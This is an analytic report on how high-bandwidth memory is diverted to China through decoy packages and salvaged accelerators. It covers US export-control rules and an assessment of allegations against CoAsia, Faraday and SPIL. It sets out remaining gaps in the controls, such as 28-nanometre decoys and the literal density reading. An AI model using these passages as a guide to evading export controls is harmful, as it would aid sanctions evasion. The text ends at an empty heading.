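# Diversion of high-bandwidth memory to China through intermediaries and salvaged chips

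## High-bandwidth memory and why it is worth diverting

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is memory for processors that need data faster than ordinary memory chips can supply. Manufacturers make it by joining several thin pieces of silicon, called dies, into a stack. Each die holds DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Companies that make AI accelerators (chips for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H20 or Huawei's Ascend 910C) mount several stacks right beside the processor. Since December 2024 the United States has barred the sale of loose stacks to China, but memory already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for that processor. Chinese accelerator makers still want foreign stacks. Analysts in 2025 and traders in 2026 described memory that entered China attached to a processor of little value, so that buyers could remove the memory and reuse it. Imported accelerators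 are a second possible source of salvaged memory.

### Inside the package

The DRAM dies in a stack communicate using through-silicon vias, which are electrical connections that run vertically through the silicon. Each via is only 3 to 5 micrometres wide, according to *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025), an analysis of how advanced China's own memory could become. Early stacks held four DRAM dies; the tallest now hold sixteen. The base die sits beneath the DRAM dies and routes every signal between the memory and the processor. It limits the speed of the whole stack, however good the memory above it is.

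A stack's maximum bandwidth in gigabytes per second is N × r / 8, where N is the number of data connections on the base die, r is the speed of each connection in gigabits per second, and 8 is the number of bits in a byte. HBM3E stacks have 1,024 data connections. The Korean news report *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) gives the top speed of each as 9.6 gigabits per second, so one stack can move about 1,230 gigabytes per second. A typical module of ordinary server memory has 64 data connections and moves around 50 gigabytes per second.

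A circuit board cannot carry that many wires so close together, so chipmakers set the stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, describes the interposer as usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring and no computing circuits. Thousands of tiny solder joints, called microbumps, connect each stack to the interposer. The whole assembly is called a package, and customers buy it as a single chip. Nvidia's Blackwell package, for example, joins two large processor dies with eight stacks. Anyone who wants to remove a stack from a finished package has to separate its microbumps without ruining the memory.

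### Why memory limits AI chips

A processor has to wait for data to arrive before it can calculate with it. Processor speeds have long grown faster than memory speeds, a gap that William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1994. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a policy commentary from AI Frontiers, explains that AI accelerators often sit idle because of this gap.

Memory bandwidth limits language models more when they generate an answer than when they process the prompt. In the first stage, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt and does a great deal of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. In the second stage, called decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, it has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory again.

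Suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes. A chip with a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second needs 25 milliseconds to read them once, so it can generate at most 40 tokens per second for a single user. At 1,600 gigabytes per second the limit is 16, and faster arithmetic would not raise either limit. Operators partly get around this by serving many users at once, because the chip can then use one reading of the weights for all of them, but it must also read the stored context of each conversation.

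Those are the bandwidths of the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950, which use the same processor dies. The 950DT has 4,000 gigabytes per second, and the 950PR, which Huawei aims at prefill, has 1,600. From the 950PR's specifications and a purported photograph, Epoch AI infers that it probably lacks HBM and uses something closer to the low-power memory found in phones. On this reading, Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for decode, where it matters most. Cheaper memory for prefill might make commercial sense even for a company with plenty of HBM, so the design alone does not prove a shortage. But the timing supports this reading, because Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR at the start of 2026, when Chinese output of HBM was very small.

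Memory also accounts for much of an accelerator's cost. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, written as the American controls came out in December 2024, estimated that memory made up 50% of the total cost of Nvidia's H100. Making and packaging the processor die accounted for another 40%, and everything else for the remaining 10%.

### A separate part from three makers

A memory company makes the memory stacks, a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC makes the processor die, and the two are joined only at packaging. Wang estimated that TSMC had about 90% of the world's capacity for the packaging process that most accelerators use. Before packaging, a stack has its own buyer, price and destination, and a government can write a rule that applies only to it. After packaging, the stack is part of a single chip, and an inspector examining that chip from the outside has to rely largely on the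 exporter's declaration for information about the memory.

A processor works only with the memory it was designed for, however, and generations of stacks differ in speed, capacity and layout. Epoch AI notes that the Samsung stacks Huawei had in storage were largely of the older HBM2E generation, which suits the earlier 910C but not the 950DT. A buyer of diverted stacks therefore needs a matching processor, which makes the market narrower than overall demand for memory would suggest.

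SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026 they took 50%, 33% and 18% of worldwide HBM revenue, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint that 박 reported (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). In February, AI Frontiers put their combined share of wafer production at 97%. Samsung may since have passed SK Hynix. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung had $8.7 billion of HBM sales in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein based the estimate on Korean export statistics, not the companies' accounts.

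This concentration is recent, as few people thought the business worth having before AI. SK Hynix produced the first HBM in 2013, after developing it with the American chip designer AMD, and demand stayed so low that Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019. Wang thinks low demand is probably also why China's leading DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), did not pursue HBM, and CXMT has been trying to catch up ever since.

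### The shortage in China

CXMT has about a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue, but HBM is much harder to make. In August 2026 The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun to make HBM3E in small quantities. Two months later sources told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of the output was usable, against around 70% at SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays from the same sources that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. They also said that its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests and would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. The August and October accounts are compatible if the earlier output was samples and trial runs, which seems the most likely explanation.

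Yields this low are partly the result of defects compounding across layers. In a simple model, a stack works only if every layer works. If each of eight layers has a 96% chance of working, about 72% of stacks work (0.96 to the eighth power); at 85% per layer, about 27% do. Factories test dies before stacking them, so this calculation is only approximate, but CXMT may be closer to SK Hynix on each step than their overall yields suggest.

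Zakaria traces part of the difficulty to bonding, the step that joins the dies. CXMT has reportedly adopted SK Hynix's method, in which the manufacturer heats and connects all the dies at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Thin dies tend to warp in this process, and SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese supplier of its compound. Export controls did not cover the bonding equipment when Zakaria wrote, so CXMT could solve these problems with practice. Zakaria expects a harder limit for the most advanced generations, because CXMT cannot buy the lithography machines it would need.

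Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links CXMT's decision to start production, even though most of the output is scrap, to China's memory shortage and the restrictions on importing equipment. Forecasts for 2026 give some idea of the shortage. AI Frontiers guessed in February that Chinese makers could produce about 7 million units, enough for some 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. (The commentary calls the units dies, but its arithmetic works only if they are whole stacks.) Epoch AI's estimate is much lower. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 but thinks Chinese HBM will suffice for only about 240,000 of them. That figure excludes the quarter of CXMT's output that Epoch AI estimates goes to other designers, but the gap between the two forecasts remains wide.

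Both figures depend on assumptions about how quickly the factories would grow, and the autumn's news suggests that the lower figure, or something below it, is more likely. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. It also noted that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without naming a source, so it is unclear where that memory came from.

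Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are competing for the available HBM as they expand production of their own accelerators. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller firms raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory prices rose. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early November Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM. It also cites a Shenzhen broker's price of about $4,000. According to Popa, Chinese firms are paying several times the normal price through unofficial channels.

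A company with finished processors but no memory to pair with them therefore has a strong motive to obtain diverted HBM. Epoch AI regards HBM as the binding constraint on Huawei's production in 2026, so every additional set of matching stacks lets Huawei complete another accelerator. But Epoch AI thinks that even very large flows would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips also do much more computing for each gigabyte of memory.

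### Four ways in

Foreign HBM can reach China in at least four ways, and finding a Samsung or SK Hynix stack in a Chinese product does not by itself show how it got there.

Chinese firms could simply buy HBM stacks before the controls took effect, and they bought a great many. According to Wang's figures, Chinese processors accounted for about 1% of the HBM consumed worldwide in 2024, yet China provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue that year. Samsung was one of the two dominant suppliers, so a fifth of its sales should be well over 1% of the world total. Buyers were most likely stockpiling memory, though the two figures may come from estimates that do not quite match. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

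China can also obtain high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lawfully inside a licensed accelerator. AI Frontiers cites the Trump administration's decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200, which has considerably more memory bandwidth than the Chinese alternatives. A data centre that installs an H200 benefits from foreign HBM without importing the stacks separately. As long as the memory stays in the H200, it has not been diverted, and Huawei gains no parts for its own chips.

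Intermediaries also export high-bandwidth memory in decoy packages, which combine good memory stacks with a low-performance processor included to make the assembly exportable. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published in November 2026, reported that the technique had begun to catch on. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, workshops in Shenzhen then heat the packages and pry off the memory.

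Finally, someone in China could remove stacks from a genuine accelerator, whether or not it entered the country legally. The export documents would not need to misdescribe the product, because it is still an accelerator when it is exported.

The dispute over diversion concerns HBM shipped in decoy packages and HBM removed from dismantled accelerators. Estimates do not always distinguish the two. Epoch AI's model, for instance, has a single category for smuggled HBM that could include either, as well as loose stacks carried over the border undeclared.

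The press usually calls this trade "smuggling", which is the right word for an undeclared loose stack but may not be for a decoy package. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole*, smugglers package banned memory with cheap processors so that it becomes a legal export. If the export is legal, the people who arrange it are not smugglers in the ordinary sense, at least not at that step. Whether an exporter who knows that the memory is the real cargo still stays within the law is a harder question, and the answer depends on the text of the rule. "Diversion" is the safer term because it covers both deliveries that the export rules forbid and deliveries that the rules allow but were meant to prevent.

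## What the US rule controls and what it leaves out

Whether a decoy package is a legal export depends mainly on one entry in the US control list, 3A090.c, and on a technical note beneath it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, created the entry in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until 31 December.

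### The density test

The entry covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density (the stack's bandwidth divided by the area it occupies) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS chose density because a chipmaker could get around a limit on plain bandwidth, at little extra cost, by using a larger number of smaller stacks that were each under the limit. Any DRAM above the density threshold counts, even if it does not meet the industry's formal HBM standard.

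An HBM stack occupies roughly 10 by 11 millimetres, or 110 square millimetres, although the size varies by maker and generation. An HBM2E stack with 1,024 connections at 3.2 gigabits per second moves about 410 gigabytes per second, a density of 3.7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack moves about 1,230 gigabytes per second, a density of about 11. It would have to cover more than 600 square millimetres to fall below the threshold, so small errors in the footprint don't affect whether it exceeds the threshold. BIS wrote in 2024 that every stack then in production exceeded it.

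Once the stack is inside a package, the exporter calculates density under the technical note by dividing the memory bandwidth of the packaged device by the area of the whole package. Large server processors can come in packages 50 millimetres on a side, or 2,500 square millimetres. One HBM3E stack in such a package gives a density of about 0.5, and four stacks give just under 2. Read literally, the note therefore takes a large package out of 3A090.c whatever its processor does. BIS probably had packages containing only memory in mind, because otherwise exporters would seldom need the separate exclusion for packages with processors. Someone shipping a decoy package could still argue for the literal reading.

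### Why an American rule covers Korean memory

Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment and software to make their stacks. The United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign goods made this way under its foreign direct product rules. The advanced computing rule covers listed goods if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if they are made in a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. BIS put 3A090.c on that list, so a Korean company needs an American licence to send a loose stack from Korea to China.

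The requirement covers China (including Hong Kong), Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places. It presumes that it will approve licences for other recipients, such as a European company with a factory in China.

A Korean maker can send HBM3E to a packaging firm in Taiwan or Malaysia without a licence unless it knows that the stacks are for a company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent. The exporter of a loose stack has to identify it as 3A090.c on the commercial invoice. Once the stack is part of a package that 3A090.c doesn't cover, the exporter no longer has to mention it on the invoice.

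### The exclusion for packaged memory

The technical note removes packages that contain both HBM and a logic chip from 3A090.c, but only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". The rule still covers HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as a control interface and includes the physical layer (the circuits that send and receive the electrical signals). An exporter therefore cannot avoid the rule by mounting an HBM stack on a simple controller chip.

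BIS said it was concerned about HBM exported as a separate part because China's own AI chips relied on imported memory. Once the memory was part of a larger item, BIS considered the controls on that item sufficient. It applied the same reasoning to two existing licence exceptions, barring loose HBM from them because someone might divert it into AI chips, but leaving finished chips containing HBM eligible.

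A temporary general licence in the same rule has a similar provision. It lets some companies send HBM to China for manufacturing. They may then sell the memory for use anywhere once it is part of a product that is not on a specified list. BIS had consumer electronics in mind. Under the 2024 text, the licence expires on 31 December 2026.

In all these provisions, BIS assumed that a memory stack can't be recovered once it is packaged with a processor. A stack that stays beside a weak processor adds nothing to China's capacity to build AI accelerators, so the reasoning is sound unless someone can remove the stack in working order.

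### Why a weak processor passes

The "controls on the larger item" are 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which cover processors. Both use Total Processing Performance (TPP), defined as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of trillions of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform per second. Chipmakers count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so TPP is the speed on the datasheet multiplied by the bit length. A chip rated at 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800.

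Performance density, the other measure, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) restated the thresholds:

| Entry | Total Processing Performance | Performance density |
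|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP below 1,600, which at 16 bits means fewer than 100 trillion operations per second, is outside every row. A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres is also outside every row unless its TPP is at least 4,800.

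Neither measure counts memory. A decoy processor that performs 5 trillion 16-bit operations per second would have a TPP of 80, a twentieth of the lowest threshold. Its TPP would still be 80 if it were packaged with eight HBM3E stacks that had a combined bandwidth of nearly 10,000 gigabytes per second. This omission hardly matters for an H100, because its processor is fast enough for the rule to control the whole package, including the memory. A decoy's slow processor would make the package easier to export, but the memory would be just as useful to whoever removes it.

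### Two readings of "dominant function"

The exclusion applies only if processing is the dominant function of the package, and the note does not explain how to tell which function dominates.

An exporter would argue that the test concerns what the parts do electrically. In any working package with a processor, the processor computes and the memory supplies it with data, so processing is the function and memory supports it. The rest of the note gives this reading some support. BIS specified that a control interface does not earn the exclusion, and a slow processor is not a control interface. BIS also set a performance threshold elsewhere, as the table above shows, but did not include one here.

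The other reading compares what the processor and the memory contribute to the package. TechRadar argues that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. The word "dominant" would also be unnecessary if any processor were enough, because BIS could have excluded every package containing one. An engineering test could measure how much of the memory's bandwidth the processor can use. A processor that could handle only 50 gigabytes per second, roughly the speed of one module of ordinary server memory, would leave about 96% of an HBM3E stack's bandwidth idle, which would be hard to explain in a package designed for processing.

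The second reading better fits the rule's purpose, since BIS wrote it to stop China from building accelerators with imported HBM. But it is hard to apply in borderline cases. Some network chips and programmable chips do modest amounts of arithmetic and still need HBM, and in these too the memory may cost more than the logic. A packaging firm could honestly mistake a decoy for one of these chips, especially if the design firm gave a plausible explanation of its use.

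BIS's rule also refers exporters to section 770.2(b) of the regulations, a general provision on parts that is directly relevant to decoys. Parts built into a machine do not normally need their own licence. They do need one if they are not normal and usual components of the machine, or if the exporter built them in to evade a licence requirement. HBM in a processor that cannot use it is not a normal component, and in a deliberate decoy the exporter includes it only to evade the requirement. This provision is a more direct answer to the exporter's argument than any theory of dominance, although a prosecutor would still have to prove what the package was for.

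### Knowledge, ownership and listed buyers

If a foreign-made package is classified under 3A090.c, the exporter needs a licence and the advanced computing rule gives the United States jurisdiction over the package. If it falls outside 3A090 entirely, that rule does not apply, and American officials need another legal basis for objecting to a shipment from Taiwan to Hong Kong.

BIS requires a licence to export loose (not yet packaged) HBM anywhere in the world when the exporter has "knowledge" that it is for a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. A memory maker therefore needs a licence to supply loose HBM to a Taiwanese design firm that it knows has a Chinese parent. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and investigators can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so a seller who asks no questions about a strange order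 may still be found to have knowledge.

A sale may also need a licence because of who the final buyer is. In 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods. BIS also has a separate foreign direct product rule for Huawei that does not depend on 3A090. It covers many goods made with US technology if the exporter knows that Huawei is a party to the deal or that the goods will go into something Huawei makes. The rule would still apply if a Huawei client bought the memory, provided the exporter knew where it would end up.

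Finally, a stack removed from a package in Shenzhen is a separate part again. Its density is back above 2, and the licence requirement covers transfers within China as well as exports to it. Selling a removed HBM3E stack to a Chinese chipmaker is therefore an unlicensed transfer under American law on either reading of "dominant function". BIS can do little about a workshop in Shenzhen. But an intermediary abroad who arranges the whole chain knows that it ends in this sale, and the regulations prohibit helping others commit a violation and acting with intent to evade the controls.

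The people involved in The Information's account of decoy shipments are in different legal positions. A memory maker that sells to an apparently genuine design firm, with no warning signs, probably breaks no rule. A packaging firm sees both the memory and the processor, so it has more reason to ask questions. The organiser has the weakest case because they know why the package exists, even if it passes the technical note. The claim that the trade is a legal loophole is at best true of one step, when someone exports the finished package without knowing what will happen to it.

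### License Exception HBM

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies send some loose stacks to packaging sites in China without a licence. It includes a procedure for tracking stacks one by one.

1. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of allied countries that includes South Korea, and must not have a Chinese parent.
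2. The memory bandwidth density must be below 3.3.
3. The designer of the finished chip must buy the stacks directly.
4. The exporter must ship them straight to the packaging site. Distributors may not take part, and other go-betweens may do so only if the packaging site has hired them for freight or customs work. The site may not be part of a Chinese facility that makes advanced chips.
5. A packaging site owned by an American or allied company must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the named designer.
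6. Any other packaging site must send the finished packages back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside them against the number shipped and then forwards the packages to the designer.
7. If the counts differ by more than 1%, the exporter has a red flag, a warning sign to resolve before releasing the packages or sending the same parties any more memory. If it cannot resolve the discrepancy, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

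Suppose an exporter ships 10,000 stacks to an independent Chinese packaging firm and 9,950 come back in finished packages. The exporter could attribute the 0.5% shortfall to ordinary assembly losses. If only 9,880 come back, the shortfall is 1.2%, and shipments stop until someone explains it. BIS expected about ten reports a year.

The density limit restricts the exception to old memory. On the footprint used above, HBM2E has a density of 3.7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which is too high to qualify, though the margin is narrow enough for the exact dimensions to matter. An older HBM2 stack, with perhaps 256 gigabytes per second on 92 square millimetres, has a density of 2.8 and qualifies. HBM3E is far too dense to qualify.

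These checks don't cover a decoy package assembled in Taiwan. Shipping the stacks from Korea to Taiwan doesn't require a licence, so nobody has to meet the exception's conditions. A distributor can handle the stacks, and nobody has to count them. The finished package then goes to China under its processor's classification.

Even for shipments under the exception, the count covers stacks only until they are packaged. It would reveal a packaging firm that kept some stacks for itself. It would not catch a company that designs decoy packages, because every stack does go into a package and BIS did not require anyone to check that it stays there.

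### The January 2025 rule on logic dies

Six weeks after the HBM rule, BIS tightened the obligations of companies that make and package processors. It had seen Chinese companies use intermediaries and shell companies to order chips, and it worried that such customers would understate a chip's performance. An earlier red flag applied only to chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

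The 2025 rule applies to logic dies made with the 16/14-nanometre generation of manufacturing or anything more advanced, and to any die with non-planar transistors. When a chip manufacturer or packaging firm exports such a die, BIS presumes that it belongs under 3A090.a, the strictest processor category. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- A designer that BIS has approved, or that meets its criteria for an "authorized" designer, can certify that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
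- A chip manufacturer that also does the packaging, outside China and the other embargoed countries, can certify that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging firm on BIS's approved list can certify the same.

For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. This is the only place where the memory makes a difference. Below 30 billion transistors a package passes with or without HBM. The DRAM dies do not add to the total either, because BIS counts only the advanced logic dies. (One paragraph of the regulation, as printed, attaches the presumption to packages *below* 30 billion transistors. BIS's explanation has it for those above, which is plainly what it meant.)

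This rule covers a decoy made at 16 nanometres, but its limit of 30 billion transistors is too high to stop one. Manufacturers can fit roughly 30 million transistors on each square millimetre at that generation, and the largest die a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 858 square millimetres, so a single 16-nanometre die cannot reach the limit. A cheap decoy would have a small fraction of 30 billion transistors, and any approved packaging firm could truthfully certify that it is under the limit.

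One reported case fits this description. TechRadar relays an April 2025 account by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the Taiwanese firm SPIL packaged HBM2E with a low-cost 16-nanometre die. SPIL's parent, ASE Technology Holding, is on the approved list. If the account is accurate, the rule was easy to get around.

A decoy designer could also use the designer certification. Under the original timetable, any design firm headquartered in Taiwan or an allied country counted as authorised until 13 April 2026 if it had no Chinese parent and agreed to supply information about itself and its orders. After that date, a firm also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status lapsed 180 days after the application. The chip manufacturer must send BIS quarterly reports on authorised designers, with product names and quantities, and a vetting form that includes a question about customers who appear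 to be overpaying. Those reports might contain signs of a decoy order.

BIS designed the procedure to catch people who pass off strong processors as weak ones. A decoy scheme uses a processor that really is weak, so its organiser can supply an accurate datasheet. The presumption also applies only to chip manufacturers and packaging firms, so a design firm that takes delivery in Taiwan and exports the finished package itself does not have to overcome it. A decoy made with the older 28-nanometre process and planar transistors falls outside the rule altogether.

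### Amendments up to December 2026

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, which would have covered many subsidiaries of Chinese chipmakers. It suspended that change two months later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, an unlisted subsidiary is not automatically subject to its parent's restrictions.

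On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that advanced AI chips need a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports a dispute over whether a loophole had existed. The rule on loose HBM had included a similar restriction since 2024, but it applied only to exporters who knew of the Chinese connection.

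The largest revision, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It introduced licence requirements for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also withdrew a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the data-centre control expressly excludes HBM under 3A090.c. The new country requirement probably excludes HBM too, because BIS placed that requirement in a paragraph from which the 2024 rule had excluded loose HBM. If so, a Korean company still does not need a licence to send HBM stacks to a packaging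 firm in Malaysia.

The November rule makes some decoys harder to produce. 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that design firms based in those five countries, or with a parent company there, can no longer rely on a transistor count certified by the manufacturer or packaging firm. The same now applies to design firms from China, Russia and other countries of concern. These firms need approved or authorised status of their own, so a shell company in Singapore could no longer use a packaging firm's certificate to get a 16-nanometre decoy through. 이 describes the target as Chinese-owned front companies that divide AI chips into parts with low transistor counts, so the concern is again strong processors. South Korea and Taiwan are not among the five countries, so a design firm there without a Chinese parent keeps the old options, as does any firm willing to use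 a 28-nanometre die.

Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions any revision to the technical note on 3A090.c. To stop a decoy, officials therefore still have to rely on the undefined phrase "dominant function" or prove what the exporter knew.

### South Korean and Taiwanese controls

Exporters in South Korea and Taiwan must also follow their own governments' rules, which do less to restrict HBM as a product. South Korea licenses strategic goods under its Foreign Trade Act, using a list based mainly on the multilateral export control agreements. The United States adopted 3A090.c outside those agreements, so the American rule did not make HBM a listed good in Korea. Korean exporters still need a permit for unlisted goods if they know or suspect that the goods are for weapons, but selling memory for a commercial AI chip would not ordinarily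 meet that condition. A separate Korean law protects DRAM manufacturing as a national core technology, but it restricts the transfer of know-how and does not stop the sale of finished memory.

Taiwan also has a Foreign Trade Act and a list of strategic high-tech commodities. Unlike Korea, it names Chinese chipmakers in its controls. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC to its list of restricted entities, and Taiwanese companies now need a permit to supply them with strategic goods. The listing gives Taiwan grounds to act against a packaging firm that knowingly supplies Huawei, whatever the US decides about the technical note. It is less useful when the shipping papers name a Hong Kong trading company as the buyer.

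## Reports of memory shipped inside low-value processors

Two reports describe decoy packages. In April 2025, analysts at SemiAnalysis named four companies that they believed formed a supply chain for them, but they inferred parts of it and published little of what they knew. In November 2026, The Information published interviews with people who said they took part in the trade, but it did not name their companies. Outsiders can check some of SemiAnalysis's claims against company accounts, while the reliability of the interviews depends on how much the anonymous sources could know and what they stood to gain by talking.

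### The allegation against CoAsia and Faraday

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) described the alleged chain in a few sentences of *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a long article about a Huawei server system. They wrote that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only distributor of HBM in Greater China, was shipping HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese firm that designs custom chips for clients and arranges their manufacture and packaging. According to the article, Faraday had the packaging firm SPIL package the stacks with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, then sent the packages to China, where Chinese companies could desolder the memory.

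The authors stated as fact that the companies dealt with each other in this way, but they were partly guessing about the packages. They thought that the makers used very weak, low-temperature solder so that the stacks would come off easily. They wrote that companies "can" recover the memory in China, but did not report that any had done so.

In the same article, they reported a rumour that Huawei was still getting wafers from TSMC through another company, but said they could not verify it. They gave no such warning about the CoAsia chain, so they presumably had better evidence for it, perhaps from supply-chain contacts, though they did not describe that evidence.

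Low-temperature solder inside the package, if confirmed, would be the best evidence of intent. Customers normally solder a chip's package onto a circuit board, which reheats the package and might melt low-temperature joints inside it. A designer who expected customers to use the processor would avoid such joints, so even one package containing them would be hard to explain as anything but a container for memory. Patel and colleagues did not report examining such a package.

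Five months later, the firm's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) instead called the chips "non-functional". That may just be loose wording, but the difference matters because an exporter could at least argue that a cheap working die is a processor, but could not claim that processing is the dominant function of a die that does nothing.

### What CoAsia's revenue can show

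The only evidence Patel and colleagues showed readers was a chart of CoAsia's revenue. They wrote that this revenue had "exploded" since the start of 2025, right after the controls came into force, and that this was no coincidence.

Companies listed in Taiwan publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. The article appeared on 16 April, so the chart can have covered at most three months of 2025. That is a short period for a distributor, because one big order can change a month's sales. The monthly figures are also totals, which don't separate HBM from the distributor's other products or Faraday from its other customers.

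SemiAnalysis later wrote that it had disclosed the scheme privately in late January 2025, but CoAsia did not have to publish its January revenue until 10 February. These dates suggest that the allegation did not originate with the chart. The analysts must have learned of the scheme in some other way, or from sales made in 2024, before exporters had to comply with the rule. This slightly supports the allegation, because it means the analysts were not simply inferring a scheme from rising revenue. But SemiAnalysis never described its source, so readers can't assess it.

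CoAsia's sales could have risen in early 2025 for other reasons. Many electronics companies were stocking up because they expected new American tariffs. Samsung had rushed to ship HBM before the December deadline, and CoAsia may have recorded some of those sales only in January. CoAsia may also have sold HBM to companies with genuine products to build.

The memory's generation makes the innocent explanations less convincing. By 2025 HBM2E was two generations behind HBM3E, and the leading accelerator makers had moved on. Patel and colleagues explain that Samsung had sold so much HBM to Chinese customers because it had failed to win business from Western accelerator makers. If HBM2E did account for CoAsia's growth, the final customers were probably Chinese, though they might still have wanted a working chip.

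### Faraday's accounts

Faraday's own results say more than the distributor's. Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025) gives revenue of NT$7,438 million for the first quarter of 2025, which was 151.9% more than in the previous quarter and 188.4% more than a year earlier. Faraday attributed the rise to mass production and advanced packaging. Its gross profit (revenue less the direct cost of what it sold) grew by only 19.2% on the quarter, to NT$1,508 million. Working backwards from these growth rates gives the figures for the end of 2024:

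| NT$ million | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,953 | 7,438 | 4,485 |
| Gross profit | 1,265 | 1,508 | 243 |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue | 43% | 20% | 5% |

Faraday kept about 5% of its extra revenue as gross profit, compared with 43% of its revenue the quarter before. A design company's margin falls like this when it starts buying expensive parts and reselling them at close to cost. HBM is an obvious candidate, although wafers and packaging services would have a similar effect.

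The accounts support one part of the allegation. Faraday apparently began to handle bought-in components on a much larger scale just after the controls took effect. The accounts can't show whether customers used the finished chips or took them apart. The thin margin also gives no sign that Faraday charged extra for legal risk, as a company that knew it was helping to evade the controls might have done, although it might have accepted a low fee for the sake of volume.

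The increase also puts a rough upper limit on the number of stacks shipped. It was NT$4,485 million, or about $136 million at the exchange rate of the time. If Faraday had earned all of it from HBM2E at an assumed $200 a stack, it would have shipped about 680,000 stacks in the quarter, enough for about 85,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The real number would be lower if other goods accounted for part of the increase, and could be zero.

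### An openly advertised packaging business

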